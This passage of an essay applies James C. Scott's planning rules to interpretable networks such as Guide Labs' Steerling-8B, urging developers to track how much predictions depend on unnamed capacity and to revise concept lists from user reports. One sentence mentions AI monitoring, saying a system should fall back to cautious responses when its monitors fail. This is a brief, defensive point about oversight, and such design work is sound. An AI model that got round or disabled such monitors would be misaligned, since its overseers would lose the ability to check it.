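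Scott praises a leaflet from Yale's health clinic as an example of planning for surprises. It recommended a varied diet because scientists would go on discovering essential nutrients, and a varied diet would probably contain some of the undiscovered ones. The equivalent in a network is spare capacity not assigned to any named concept, such as the unnamed part of Steerling-8B. This capacity is harder to interpret, so developers should track how much the network's predictions depend on it and investigate any sudden rise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a system should be able to switch to cautious responses when its monitors stop working properly.

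Scott's last rule is to plan on human inventiveness by assuming that people who join a project later will know how to improve it. Guide Labs fixes its list of concepts before training, which has the advantage of giving different training runs the same categories. It could still revise the list between versions, using reports from people who work with the network. If doctors keep correcting the same concept score by hand, for example, the list may be missing a concept they use every day.
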